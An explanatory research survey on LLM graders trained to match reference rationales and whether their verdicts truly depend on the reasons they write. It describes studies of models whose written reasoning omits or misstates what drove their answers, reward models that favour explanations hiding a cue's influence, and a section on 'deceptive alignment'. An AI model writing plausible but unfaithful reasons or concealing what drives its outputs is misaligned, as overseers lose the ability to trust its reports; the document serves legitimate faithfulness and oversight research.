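# Does training AI graders on reference reasons make their verdicts depend on those reasons?

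## Graders that give reasons, and what it means for a verdict to rest on them

A grader is a language model that evaluates answers, usually ones written by other language models. In the most common arrangement, it reads a prompt and two candidate answers, writes a few sentences of analysis, called its rationale, and ends with a verdict on which answer is better. Researchers also call a grader an LLM judge, or a generative reward model when its verdicts are used to train another model. An older design, the scalar reward model, assigns each answer a single number and gives no reasons.

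The reasons are a large part of the appeal of these graders, because a rationale looks like a record of how the grader reached its verdict, whereas a bare score gives developers nothing to check. Since early 2026, several teams have also rewarded graders for giving the same reasons as human annotators or stronger models. Graders trained this way write reasons that look better, but their verdicts may not depend on those reasons.

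### Preference labels and outcome reward

Training starts from preference labels, each of which records which of two answers people (or sometimes a stronger model) preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 of these labels. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. The team averaged the three closest scores for each pair, but dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. Grader training commonly reduces the result to a single bit, A or B. The short justifications can be turned into reference rationales, which newer methods compare with the grader's own reasons.

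Reinforcement learning uses the labels to train the grader. The grader produces several judgments of the same pair, a formula gives each judgment a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that judgments with above-average reward become more likely. Researchers first used prompting, then fine-tuning on examples, before adopting this method, according to a short history in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026).

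The simplest formula is the outcome reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a small grader to choose between short stories. Outcome reward raised its share of correct verdicts from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training the same model to imitate a larger model's written reasoning brought it to only 64.7%.

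But the formula does not include the rationale. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that under such a reward, a grader can choose a winner by length or style and then write judgments that support the choice. Developers sometimes leave a grader's free-form reasoning unsupervised on purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader earned reward only for the output fields that a program could check.

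In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, a story-writing model was trained on the grader's verdicts, not on any rationale the grader wrote. The model produced two new stories for each prompt, the grader compared them in both orders, and an update made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. Graders that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of test pairs, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, a larger grader preferred the story-writing model trained with a verdict-only grader. The two kinds of grader had also been trained differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of writing reasons. Still, it is a reason not to treat a fuller rationale as a sign of a better reward.

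### One verdict, two reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a user who writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A expresses sympathy and then offers advice in three bullet points. Answer B, a single paragraph, explains that such anxiety involves the amygdala, tells the user to practise more and mentions exposure therapy. A is labelled the better answer. One judgment also picks A, but the reason it gives is that the bullets are easy to scan, while the reason in the reference rationale is A's empathy.

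Both judgments earn the same outcome reward. Lai and colleagues call the judgment that cites bullet points "spurious correctness", a correct verdict whose rationale does not match the reference. If the bullet points do drive the verdict, any model trained on such verdicts will be rewarded for bullet points even when the bulleted answer is the cold one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, show the same split between two real models. A user had asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that human experts preferred. The experts had listed four reasons, including that the losing answer left out the product's name and exceeded 100 characters. o3's rationale contained three of the four, and o3-mini's contained none. o3-mini instead cited emoji and clear labels as strengths, and it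 credited the winning answer for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the character count.

The comparison only sets one text beside another, so it cannot show whether o3 judged by the facts and o3-mini by the surface. A model could write a rationale about bullets when it had in fact responded to the warmth of answer A, or about empathy when it had responded to the bullets.

### Agreement, text dependence and reason dependence

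Let *x* be the prompt, *A* and *B* the answers, *z* the rationale and *v* the verdict. A grader that reasons first samples *z* from p(*z* | *x*, *A*, *B*), and then samples *v* from p(*v* | *x*, *A*, *B*, *z*). Because the network still has both answers as input when it produces the verdict, the verdict need not depend on the rationale.

Agreement is how closely *z* matches a reference rationale. It is a property of the text alone, and *v* does not enter into it.

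Text dependence concerns the second draw. To test it, an experimenter keeps the prompt and answers fixed, replaces *z* with an edited version (for example, one that calls B the kinder answer), and checks whether the verdict changes.

For reason dependence the experimenter edits the answer instead. If the rationale cites A's empathy, the test is to rewrite A's kind sentences as cold ones, leave the bullets and the length alone, let the grader start afresh, and look at the verdict. Averaged over all the rationales the grader might write, the chance of a verdict is

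p(*v* | *x*, *A*, *B*) = Σ p(*z* | *x*, *A*, *B*) · p(*v* | *x*, *A*, *B*, *z*), with the sum running over *z*.

A fact in the answers can therefore reach the verdict through the written text or around it. Four imaginary graders, all of which prefer A, show how far the properties can separate. (A is the longer of the two answers as well as the warmer one.)

| What drives the verdict | What the rationale cites | Agreement | Text dependence | Reason dependence |
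|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's coldness, before any writing | B's coldness | High | No | Yes |
| Length, before any writing | A's empathy | High | No | No |
| Length, by way of a sentence about empathy | A's empathy | High | Yes | No |
| Bullet points | Bullet points | Low | Either | Yes |

The grader that reacts to B's coldness has its verdict before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer" in models that solve problems. Editing the grader's rationale doesn't change the verdict, but the rationale is still true, because the verdict would have been different if B had been kinder. A test that looks only at the text would therefore wrongly fail this grader.

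The same test would wrongly pass a grader that bases its verdict on its written reason but chooses that reason by length. Suppose training has taught the grader to write "more empathetic" about whichever answer is longer, and then to base its verdict on that sentence. Reversing the sentence reverses the verdict. But if A is the longer answer and is rewritten to be cold at the same length, the grader still writes that A is more empathetic and still prefers it. A grader that first decides by length and then writes the reference reason has the same mismatch. Both are cases of mimicry, in which agreement is high but the verdict comes from something the rationale does not name.

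A verdict can show reason dependence even if its rationale is incomplete. If the verdict depends on both a response's coldness and its length, a rationale that mentions only the coldness cites a real cause but omits another. A faithful rationale has to cite real causes of the verdict and include all the major ones.

Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness also requires the written reasoning to influence the verdict. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines it so that the prompt must influence the answer through the written reasoning. By that definition, the grader that reacts to coldness at once is unfaithful, however accurate its report. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) likewise classes reasoning that rationalises a predetermined answer as unfaithful. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, because a model may describe its decision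 correctly in text that has no influence on it. Which definition to use depends on the rationale's purpose. Correcting a grader by correcting its reasoning requires text dependence, while reason dependence is the property to test if one wants to know whether the grader responds to empathy or to bullets.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also have evidence that a model's written reasoning can influence its answer without being honest about what prompted it, or the reverse, though they studied models answering multiple-choice questions, not graders. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Then they tracked the model's confidence in that answer after each step of its reasoning. In two small models trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the written steps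 often led towards the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. In the larger QwQ-32B, confidence was high from the start and stayed roughly level, even where the text explicitly attributed the answer to the hint.

Resemblance is a weak guide to causal effect inside the network too. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. The study then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. When overlap was above the median, the effect was also above the median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This study also tested models that solve problems rather than grade answers.

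*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports an experiment in which graders saw answers with invented tags. Their verdicts shifted towards answers tagged with a recent date or a human source, but their justifications never mentioned the tags. This is direct evidence that a grader's rationale can omit a cause of its verdict, though these graders had not been trained on reference rationales.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

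The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is older than graders that write reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated the two qualities, which many researchers had conflated. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. One of their examples, a component that learned from human-supplied explanations to explain a model's decisions, resembles a present-day grader. They wrote that plausibility dominates in such a system and nothing guarantees faithfulness.

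Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of an explanation or human gold labels, because both push the test towards what people think the model ought to do. By that rule, agreement with a reference rationale measures plausibility. They also thought that perfect faithfulness would probably never be found, and called for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

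A second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), contains what amounts to an early description of mimicry. Its imagined system has two parts. A selector highlights words in a film review, and a predictor sees only those words and labels the review positive or negative. The selector has learned to highlight what human annotators highlight. One review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, but its writer is disappointed that the film is so short. The system highlights "disappointed" and predicts "negative", which looks like an ordinary misreading. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the selector reacts to "Iran" by highlighting "disappointed" instead. The prediction depends entirely on the highlighted text, yet that text conceals the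 role of "Iran".

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) applied the two definitions to language models that explain themselves. They argued that training on human feedback makes such explanations more convincing but may also make them less faithful. They based this argument on incentives and did not measure any loss of faithfulness.

Human reference reasons may have the same weakness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of the annotators' justifications it analyzed, although earlier studies had found that style substantially sways human judgments. The paper attributes the low figure to its instructions, which told annotators to attend to substance. That may be right, but the figure would be just as low if style had swayed the annotators and they had not mentioned it.

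### "Fidelity" and "deceptive alignment"

Two terms in the recent literature on graders are easy to misread, because both refer to measures of agreement with references. Lai and colleagues report a "fidelity score", the share of pairs for which the verdict matches the label and the rationale matches a reference explanation from someone else. In the older literature that Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed, fidelity was how well an explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, reproduces the decisions of the model it explains. Chen and colleagues use "intermediate faithfulness" for scores that compare a grader's judgments with references derived from human feedback.

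The use of "deceptive alignment" has moved further from the term's original meaning. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on o3 and o3-mini, apply it to any grader that predicts the right label for the wrong reasons, and cite *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In that earlier paper, the term describes a hypothetical model whose goal differs from the one its training rewards. Three conditions must hold: the goal extends beyond the next update to the model's parameters, the model has some grasp of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Such a model performs well during training to keep its goal intact, and may pursue that goal once the threat has passed.

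A grader can prefer bullet points without meeting any of these conditions. It may have learned a shortcut that usually earns the reward. The two meanings also call for different tests. A grader that was deceptively aligned in the 2019 sense would have an incentive to write exactly what the references contain, so it could score well on the measure that Wang and colleagues propose for detecting deceptive alignment.

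## Why a reward for matching references does not settle what drives the verdict

To compute a reference reward, the training program compares the grader's verdict with a label and its rationale with a reference rationale. This doesn't measure how the network got from the two answers to the verdict, so graders that write the same text earn the same reward, even if the rationale drives the verdict in one of them and has no influence on it in another.

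### Two graders with the same output

Let *x* now stand for the grader's whole input, that is, the prompt and both answers, and let *r* stand for its rationale. R(*x*, *r*, *v*) is the reward for one judgment, with the label and the reference rationale for *x* built into R. The expected reward on *x* is

Σ p(*r*, *v* | *x*) · R(*x*, *r*, *v*), with the sum running over all rationales and verdicts.

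This formula depends on the grader only through p(*r*, *v* | *x*), the joint distribution of its rationales and verdicts. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the outcome reward, which depends only on how often each verdict occurs. A reference reward also depends on which rationale accompanies which verdict, but on nothing else about the grader.

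Two graders could both write r_A, a rationale favouring A, when A is the better answer, and r_B, a rationale favouring B, when B is better. The text-driven grader bases its verdict on the rationale it has written. The direct grader works out the better answer before it writes anything, produces a rationale to match, and then gives its original verdict, whatever the text says. Both graders produce the same outputs on every pair, so they receive the same rewards.

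Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, describe this ambiguity in models that solve problems. If the answer *v* to a problem *x* comes from the rationale *r*, the joint distribution factorises as p(*x*) p(*r* | *x*) p(*v* | *r*). If the model settles the answer first and then justifies it, the distribution factorises as p(*x*) p(*v* | *x*) p(*r* | *x*, *v*). The second model can reproduce any distribution that the first generates, so telling them apart requires intervening on the rationale.

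Ye and colleagues also tested rationales that the small model Llama 3 8B had written for school maths problems. The model reached the correct answer on 86% of the training problems, but only 52% of the problems had a rationale whose steps also worked on similar problems. So a correct answer does not establish that the reasoning given with it is sound. Even the stricter test shows only that the steps are sound, since a model can write sound steps and still take its answer from somewhere else.

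### The swap effect

The swap effect puts a number on the difference between the text-driven and the direct grader:

D(*x*) = P(*v* = A | *x*, do(r_A)) − P(*v* = A | *x*, do(r_B))

The notation do(*r*), from causal inference, means that an experimenter inserts the rationale *r* instead of letting the grader write its own. (Actual experiments also edit the grader's text or cut it short.) D(*x*) measures how much the verdict on a single pair *x* depends on the text. It is 1 if the verdict always follows the inserted text, and 0 if the text makes no difference. On every pair, D is 1 for the text-driven grader and 0 for the direct grader.

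Training does not determine D because D's two terms require opposed rationales for the same pair, and a grader normally writes only one. If A is clearly better, a well-trained grader writes r_A almost every time, and training ensures that the verdict A follows it. Training almost never samples the verdict that would follow r_B on that pair. If training draws eight judgments per pair and r_B has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each, it appears about once in 125,000 such pairs.

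On closer pairs, the grader may write r_A in some samples and r_B in others, and these samples do reveal D. The network computes the verdict's probabilities from *x* and the text so far, so they are the same whether the grader wrote that text or somebody inserted it. If a grader writes its reasons first, the ambiguity that Ye and colleagues describe therefore applies only to rationales it hardly ever writes.

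Even where opposed rationales do occur, the obvious reward formulas don't push D upwards. Suppose the label is A and the grader has mistakenly written r_B. Under an outcome reward the verdict A still earns 1 and the verdict B earns 0, so training pushes the grader to disregard what it has just written. A separate bonus for agreement changes nothing, because r_B earns the same bonus whichever verdict comes next. If the grader earns reward only when verdict and rationale both match, then both verdicts earn 0 after r_B and training pushes neither way. (A reward for consistency between the rationale and the verdict would raise D here, but it would sometimes pay for a wrong verdict.)

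Any text dependence on this pair must therefore carry over from other pairs, in which r_B was the right rationale and B the right verdict. A network can earn full reward either by learning to prefer whichever answer the rationale favours or by learning to judge the answers directly, and only the first would carry text dependence over to this pair.

### A worked example

Suppose each of 100 training pairs contains exactly one factual error. The label marks the answer without the error as better, and the reference rationale identifies the error. In 95 of the pairs, the accurate answer is also longer.

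A grader that decides by accuracy names the error every time and gets all 100 verdicts right. A grader that decides by length names the same errors, because the references contain them, but then chooses the longer answer and gets 95 verdicts right. If a judgment earns 1 when both the verdict and the rationale match the reference and 0 otherwise, the mean rewards are 1.00 and 0.95. If the verdict and the rationale each count for half the reward, the means are 1.00 and 0.975.

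An experimenter can tell these graders apart by repairing the cited error and planting it in the other answer, while keeping both answers at their original length. This flips every verdict of the accuracy grader and none of the length grader's. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, proposes a similar test for written reasoning in general, which is to change the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

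| What drives the verdict | Mean reward | Verdicts that flip when the error moves | Swap effect D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by way of the rationale | 1.00 | 100 of 100 | 1 |
| Accuracy, before any writing | 1.00 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| Length | 0.95 | 0 of 100 | 0 |

It takes both tests to identify all three graders.

The length grader's text does contain some evidence of how it decides. In 5 of the 100 training pairs, it names an error in the answer it prefers, which a careful reader might notice or put down to chance. After the experimenter moves the errors, it does this in 95 pairs.

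If the length grader's rationales gave length as the reason for preferring A, they would never match a reference. Its mean reward would drop from 0.95 to 0 (or from 0.975 to 0.475 with the divided reward), a far larger loss than from those five mistakes. Deciding by accuracy still earns the highest reward, but a grader that decides by length earns much more by citing errors than by citing length. Real references may have a similar slant, since the annotators behind HelpSteer2-Preference seldom cited style.

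The advantage of deciding by accuracy also depends on the labels. If the annotators had leaned towards longer answers, and had chosen the longer one in three of the five pairs where length and accuracy disagree, the length grader would match 98 labels and the accuracy grader 97. An outcome reward would then favour the length grader.

### Why finding a defect may lead a grader to use it

This length grader is odd because it finds the error in every pair and writes it down, but does not use it to decide the verdict. A reference rationale might say that answer B dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1920 instead of 1919, and no surface feature of the answers would lead a grader to write that. To match such references consistently, the grader has to locate the error. It then needs only one more rule to gain the missing 0.05, which is that the answer with the error loses in every pair.

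Writing the reasons first should help as well. The grader then states the error just before giving its verdict, and on a hard comparison, writing may let it work through steps that it could not complete otherwise. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suggest that outcome rewards may similarly favour open reasoning, because models struggle with logical reasoning unless they write out the steps, so mentioning a factor helps a model to weigh it.

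Like Lewis-Lim and colleagues, they added a Stanford professor's supposed opinion to questions and selected the cases where it changed a model's answer. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained mainly with rewards for correct answers, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases. The figure was 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but not its reasoning training. The two models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison supports the argument only indirectly.

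The network will learn the extra rule, however simple, only if training favors it. In the example, length already gives the right verdict in 95 pairs, so only the other five can teach the grader a better rule. They may not, because a grader that always picks the longer answer gets the same low reward on every attempt at them, and no attempt scores above average. Unless the grader occasionally tries the other verdict, the shortcut can persist indefinitely. Researchers have also probed graders' activations and found some that held a better answer than the verdict, so a grader can have the relevant information and not use it.

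These incentives suggest that a grader will learn to use the defect if the references are specific to the pair, and if the longer response is often the less accurate one and the labels then favor the more accurate one. The comparison must also be too hard to decide before writing the rationale. The shortcut is more likely if the references mostly cite a few general merits, such as clarity or thoroughness, that a grader can mention without checking anything. It is also more likely if the grader can reach the verdict at a glance, because the rationale then has nothing to add. But if a defect is so hard to find that the grader cannot name it at all, agreement with the references will be low and the problem will be visible. Mimicry is most likely where the expected reason is easy to write and the verdict is easy to reach without using that reason.

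A model can also learn a shortcut that is much less reliable than length is in the example. In one experiment from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a small model, Gemma 3 1B, was trained on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess at the answer. The guess was right 75% of the time, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the score a model would get by copying the guess. During training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its written reasoning seldom mentioned them. It probably relied on the shortcut because the arithmetic was difficult for it. This was not mimicry in the full sense, because the model had no reference reasons to imitate.

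The same experiment offers some direct evidence that the reward does not determine what drives the answer. The team repeated the training with the same reward but four modified update rules, one of which blocked the direct route from the prompt to the answer during updates. Most of these versions also ended up near 75%. The team then altered the guess, either in the prompt or where the reasoning repeated it, and measured how far the answer's probabilities shifted. Over the course of ordinary training, the copy in the prompt came to matter increasingly more than the copy in the reasoning. With three of the four modified rules, the copy in the reasoning mattered about as much or more. However, the modified models also mentioned the guess far more often, so this doesn't compare models with identical outputs.

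### Reward models that prefer reasons without the cue

Scoring a model's rationales may also teach it which reasons to leave out. Most of the evidence comes from models that solve problems while a reward model rates their reasoning, but a grader in training is in much the same position because its reasons are scored too.

In early work, Chua and Evans took cases in which a cue, such as a professor's opinion, had changed a model's answer, and sampled the model ten more times on each question. This gave them pairs of responses with the same answer, in which only one response acknowledged the cue's influence. An outcome reward would have scored both responses in a pair equally. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, rated each response separately from 0 to 10, with a prompt telling it to rate responses higher if they followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that did not acknowledge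 the cue got the higher rating 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the model that had written it.

Some questions told the model not to let the cue influence it, so GPT-4o may have penalised responses that admitted breaking that instruction. But the preference also appeared with the professor's opinion and with another cue that carried no such instruction. Length is harder to rule out. When Chua and Evans always picked the shorter response, they got the one that hid the cue's influence 69% to 82% of the time, so a preference for shorter responses could produce a similar result. Chua and Evans also had no access to the reward models that developers used in training, and GPT-4o with a short prompt is a rough substitute.

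*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested two purpose-built reward models and then trained models on their preferences. In one task, a model solved maths problems with the solution in its prompt but was told not to use it. The larger reward model gave lower scores to correct responses if they acknowledged using the solution. In the other task, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

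The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to prefer responses that the reward model had ranked highly, and counted misleading explanations before and after. They counted an explanation as misleading if it didn't acknowledge the cue and the answer matched the cue only when the cue was present. The share of misleading explanations rose in six of eight comparisons. The largest rise was on the pronoun task with the larger reward model, from 14.1% to 25.0% when they took the majority answer from 16 samples. With the smaller reward model, the share on the same task fell from 14.1% to 9.8%. This training can therefore increase the pressure to hide a cue, but the effect varies with the reward model.

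Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the reward model information that was not in the response. They ran each prompt again without the cue, and if the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response stating that the model had used the cue. With the larger reward model, two versions of this method lowered the share on the pronoun task from 25.0% to 7.5% and 11.7%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same diagnosis, that a reward model given only the generated text cannot distinguish reasoning from later rationalisation.

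Later papers report similar results. *C2-Faith* (2026) finds that language models acting as judges systematically overrate the completeness of reasoning with missing steps. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer reward models on solutions to maths and coding problems. Some of these solutions were correct only because the prompt leaked the answer. Among the solutions the reward models accepted, the share with correct answers was higher than the share with reasoning independent of the leak, by 9.4 percentage points in maths and 7.15 in coding.

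Part of that gap comes from the design, because the team set the acceptance threshold to maximise accuracy, and a correct answer copied from the leak counts as accurate. Still, the reward models evidently did not screen out such solutions. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the gap by measuring how early the solver became confident of its answer and attaching a warning to solutions where this happened suspiciously early. As in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, the improvement came from evidence about the solver that was not in its written reasoning.

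## Rewarding graders for naming the reasons human annotators gave

RationaleRM is a method for training graders to list the reasons that human annotators gave. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, introduced it in February 2026 in the paper that compared o3 with o3-mini. They trained each of two graders twice, once with an outcome reward and once with a reference reward, and kept the rest of the training the same. They wanted a grader's reasons to "structurally necessitate its final label", so that the label would depend on the reasons, but their reward measures how well those reasons agree with the annotators' reasons.

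### From comments to a list of defects

The references come from the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split the comments on each pair of answers into separate points, which the team calls atomic rationales. The team told it to keep specific problems the annotators pointed out and to merge duplicates. It dropped vague or neutral remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted each other.

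In one pair, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The first answer suggests that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains the difference between metaphors and literal claims. The second answer replies that no sources support the story. Three annotators commented on the pair, and GPT-5 extracted three defects from their comments, all in the first answer: it offers no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark, it never directly refutes the user's claim, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. GPT-5 discarded one annotator's remark that the second answer was better because it was "less subjective".

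The resulting reference is a list of defects, with almost no praise or general impressions. It can include defects in the answer the annotators preferred. In the Tips advertisements, for instance, one of the four human reasons was that the winning answer left out the idea of playing in advance.

For testing, the team drew 250 pairs from each of four areas (general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks), using only pairs with three to seven reasons (4.37 on average). The researchers read 93 of GPT-5's lists and found that they reflected the original comments faithfully.

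### MetaJudge and rationale consistency

The grader lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. In a procedure called MetaJudge, another language model compares this list with the human annotators' list. It scores each match from 0, if the point is missing, contradicted or too vague, to 1, if the grader makes the same point with the same evidence. Each of the grader's reasons can match only one human reason, so that a broad complaint, such as that an answer ignores the instructions, doesn't count several times.

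Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the grader recovers:

RC = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ₖ / *H*ₖ, with the sum running over the *N* test pairs.

Here *H*ₖ is the number of human reasons for pair *k*, and *S*ₖ is the total score of the best one-to-one matching. This measures recall, so a longer list would have an advantage, and the team had every model list the same number of reasons, such as five, to prevent that.

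MetaJudge's prompt contains only the two lists of reasons, without the answers or the verdict, so the matching model cannot check whether a reason is true or whether it supports the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the team counted two different complaints as a match. A user had asked how to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports, and the annotators objected that answer A's command would disable all imports. The trained grader instead wrote that A failed to mention a possible need to adjust imports by hand. It also credited B with a warning about compatibility, but in the abridged answers that the paper prints, the warning about errors is in A.

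Wang and colleagues scored the same graders with Qwen-Plus and with DeepSeek-R1 to test whether the choice of matching model mattered. The two sets of scores were almost identical (R² = 0.983), so the choice between these two models made little difference. However, the two models could both tend to accept loose matches.

The team then tested 19 models, whose verdicts agreed with the human labels roughly 76% to 82% of the time. Rationale consistency varied far more. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower, at about 0.21. GPT-5 scored 0.36. The paper doesn't report how well one annotator's reasons would match another's, so it is hard to tell how far even GPT-5 is from the highest score a grader could be expected to reach.

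As in the Tips example, a low score does not show that o3-mini judged by surface cues. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and that text may have mentioned a defect that o3-mini left out of its list.

### The training reward

During training, the team replaced recall with average precision, which also rewards a grader for putting matching reasons near the top of its list. Precision at rank *k*, or P@*k*, is the share of the first *k* reasons that match a human reason. Average precision adds up P@*k* at each rank with a match and divides the sum by the number of human reasons.

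Suppose the annotators gave four reasons, and the grader's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3, so average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches were at ranks 2 and 4, average precision would be (1/2 + 2/4)/4 = 0.25.

The full reward is this number multiplied by the outcome reward. In the first case, the grader earns 0.42 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict with no matching reasons also earns 0. Lai and colleagues also require both the verdict and the rationale to be right, but they give no partial credit for the rationale.

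Reasons that match nothing barely lower the grader's reward if they come last. In the example, adding six such reasons leaves the reward at 0.42. If a seventh, at rank 10, does match, the reward rises to 0.49. The team did not fix the list's length during training, so a grader can gain by adding plausible guesses at the end.

The training algorithm compares eight judgments of each pair with one another. If all eight verdicts are right, an outcome reward gives each judgment 1, and the grader learns nothing from that pair. The product reward still favours the judgments whose reasons match better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the same advantage for their own related reward in *EnGRICH*. A grader can therefore learn more from the same pairs with a reference reward, whether or not its verdicts depend on the reasons.

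### Accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as graders and tested them on JudgeBench and RM-Bench. JudgeBench has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, where one answer is objectively correct. Training with the reference reward instead of the outcome reward raised JudgeBench accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller grader and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. The paper's text puts both gains above 7 points, but its table gives 9.1 and 6.3. RM-Bench presents good and bad answers in several styles to test whether formatting misleads the grader. Accuracy there rose less, from 83.6% to 86.7% for the smaller grader and from 84.9% to 87.1% for the larger one.

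These gains are the best evidence that the reference reward did more than change the wording of the reasons, since a change in wording alone would have left the verdicts the same. JudgeBench's labels don't come from the HelpSteer3 annotators, so a grader can't score well on it just by learning those annotators' preferences. Verdict accuracy during training was nearly identical under the two rewards, which suggests that the outcome-reward grader learned something that worked on the training pairs but transferred less well.

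Some of the results come from few examples. The larger grader's coding score on JudgeBench rose the most, from 76.2% to 95.2%. Wang and colleagues take the improvement on code as a sign that the grader had learned to "genuinely verify code logic". But JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs, so the difference is eight pairs. The same grader scored 82.1% on JudgeBench's maths questions under both rewards.

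The results also don't include the untrained graders, so the gap could mean either that the reference reward improved the graders' judgment or that it prevented damage caused by the outcome reward.

Li and colleagues did include untrained graders when they used a version of this reward as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over seven benchmarks, their Qwen3-4B grader scored 62.9% before training, 65.9% with an outcome reward and 65.9% with the reference reward. Gemma3-12B scored 63.1%, 67.4% and 66.6%. The reference reward improved both graders, but no more than the outcome reward did. However, it could use only the 12,000 pairs that came with human comments, while the outcome reward used 60,000. Nearly equal accuracy from a fifth of the data could count in the reference reward's favour. Li and colleagues also used different models from Wang and colleagues, so their experiment doesn't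 confirm or overturn the original gains.

### Changes in the written reasons

The two rewards had opposite effects on the reasons. DeepSeek-R1 scored them for rationale consistency and also labelled common flaws.

| Measure | Untrained grader | Outcome reward | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 pairs | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
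| Reasons citing concrete evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Praise of one answer without a comparison | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Reasons about style only | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Claims that nobody could check | 2.3% | 21.2% | At most 0.21% |

Human annotators gave an average of 4.37 reasons per pair, so the rise from 0.25 to 0.37 means that the grader recovered about half a reason more per pair. The gain may be smaller on new material. An appendix describes the HelpSteer3 set as serving "both training and evaluation", so the grader may have already seen some of the test pairs.

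The fall in flawed reasons is large, but it follows fairly directly from the reward. GPT-5 had removed vague remarks from the references and kept only specific problems, and MetaJudge gives no credit for generalities, so a reason like "Response B is more detailed" could earn almost nothing. One-sided praise would have nearly disappeared even if the grader's verdicts had not changed.

The deterioration under the outcome reward is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grader often picks the winner first and then praises it, and that it replaces demanding checks with easier cues. They may be right, but an outcome reward also gives a grader no incentive to write its checks down. The graders' written reasons seem to have deteriorated more than their judgment. If style had come to dominate the verdicts as much as it did the written reasons, accuracy should have suffered on RM-Bench,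 which its designers built to expose style bias. Yet the two graders trained with the outcome reward scored 83.6% and 84.9% there, better than at least nine of the twelve published models in the paper's comparison.

### Using the graders to train another model

The team also used the larger grader's verdicts to reward another model. They briefly fine-tuned Qwen-30B-A3B-Base to follow instructions, then trained one copy on verdicts from the grader trained with the outcome reward and another on verdicts from the grader trained with the reference reward. They tested both copies on Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares a model's answers with a baseline's.

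On hard prompts, the two copies scored 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On creative writing, they scored 62.0% and 69.1%, a difference well outside the intervals. The score before this training was 41.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to constraints hidden in creative prompts, such as required elements and word limits, which a careful grader would check. They did not test this explanation directly, for example by counting how often each model broke one.

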